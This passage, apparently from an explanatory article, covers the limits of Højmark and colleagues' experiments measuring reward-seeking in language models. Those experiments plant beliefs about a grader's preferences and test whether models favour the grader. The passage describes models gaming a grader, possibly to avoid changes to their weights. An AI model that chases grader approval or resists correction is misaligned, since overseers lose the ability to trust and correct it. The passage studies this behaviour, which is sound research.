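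One reader objected that safety training might have made the models follow the leadership's wishes over the grader's, and that a company policy on quotation marks is a strange thing for a model to give weight to. The first objection matters for claims about released models because the o3 versions tested had no safety training. However, gpt-oss-120b did have safety training and still tended to favour the grader. The reader also noted that the experiments measure only behaviour and don't identify a representation of the grader inside the model.

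Højmark and colleagues list further limits. The rise comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. The extra training might change more about the model than the intended belief. The method also needed a lot of adjustment to work reliably, so a gap of zero in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't instill the belief. More capable models might recognize the false beliefs as planted.

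Even a reliable gap doesn't show what motivates the model. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that wanting a high reward in the current episode is only one of several similar motives, and that others are at least about as plausible. Højmark and colleagues' definition also includes models that please the grader for some later purpose, such as avoiding changes to their weights. A follow-up list of research questions, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, treats that case as the strongest reason to expect reward-seeking to make a model harder to correct through training. A model that uses single quotation marks because the grader likes them could have any of these motives and show the same gap.
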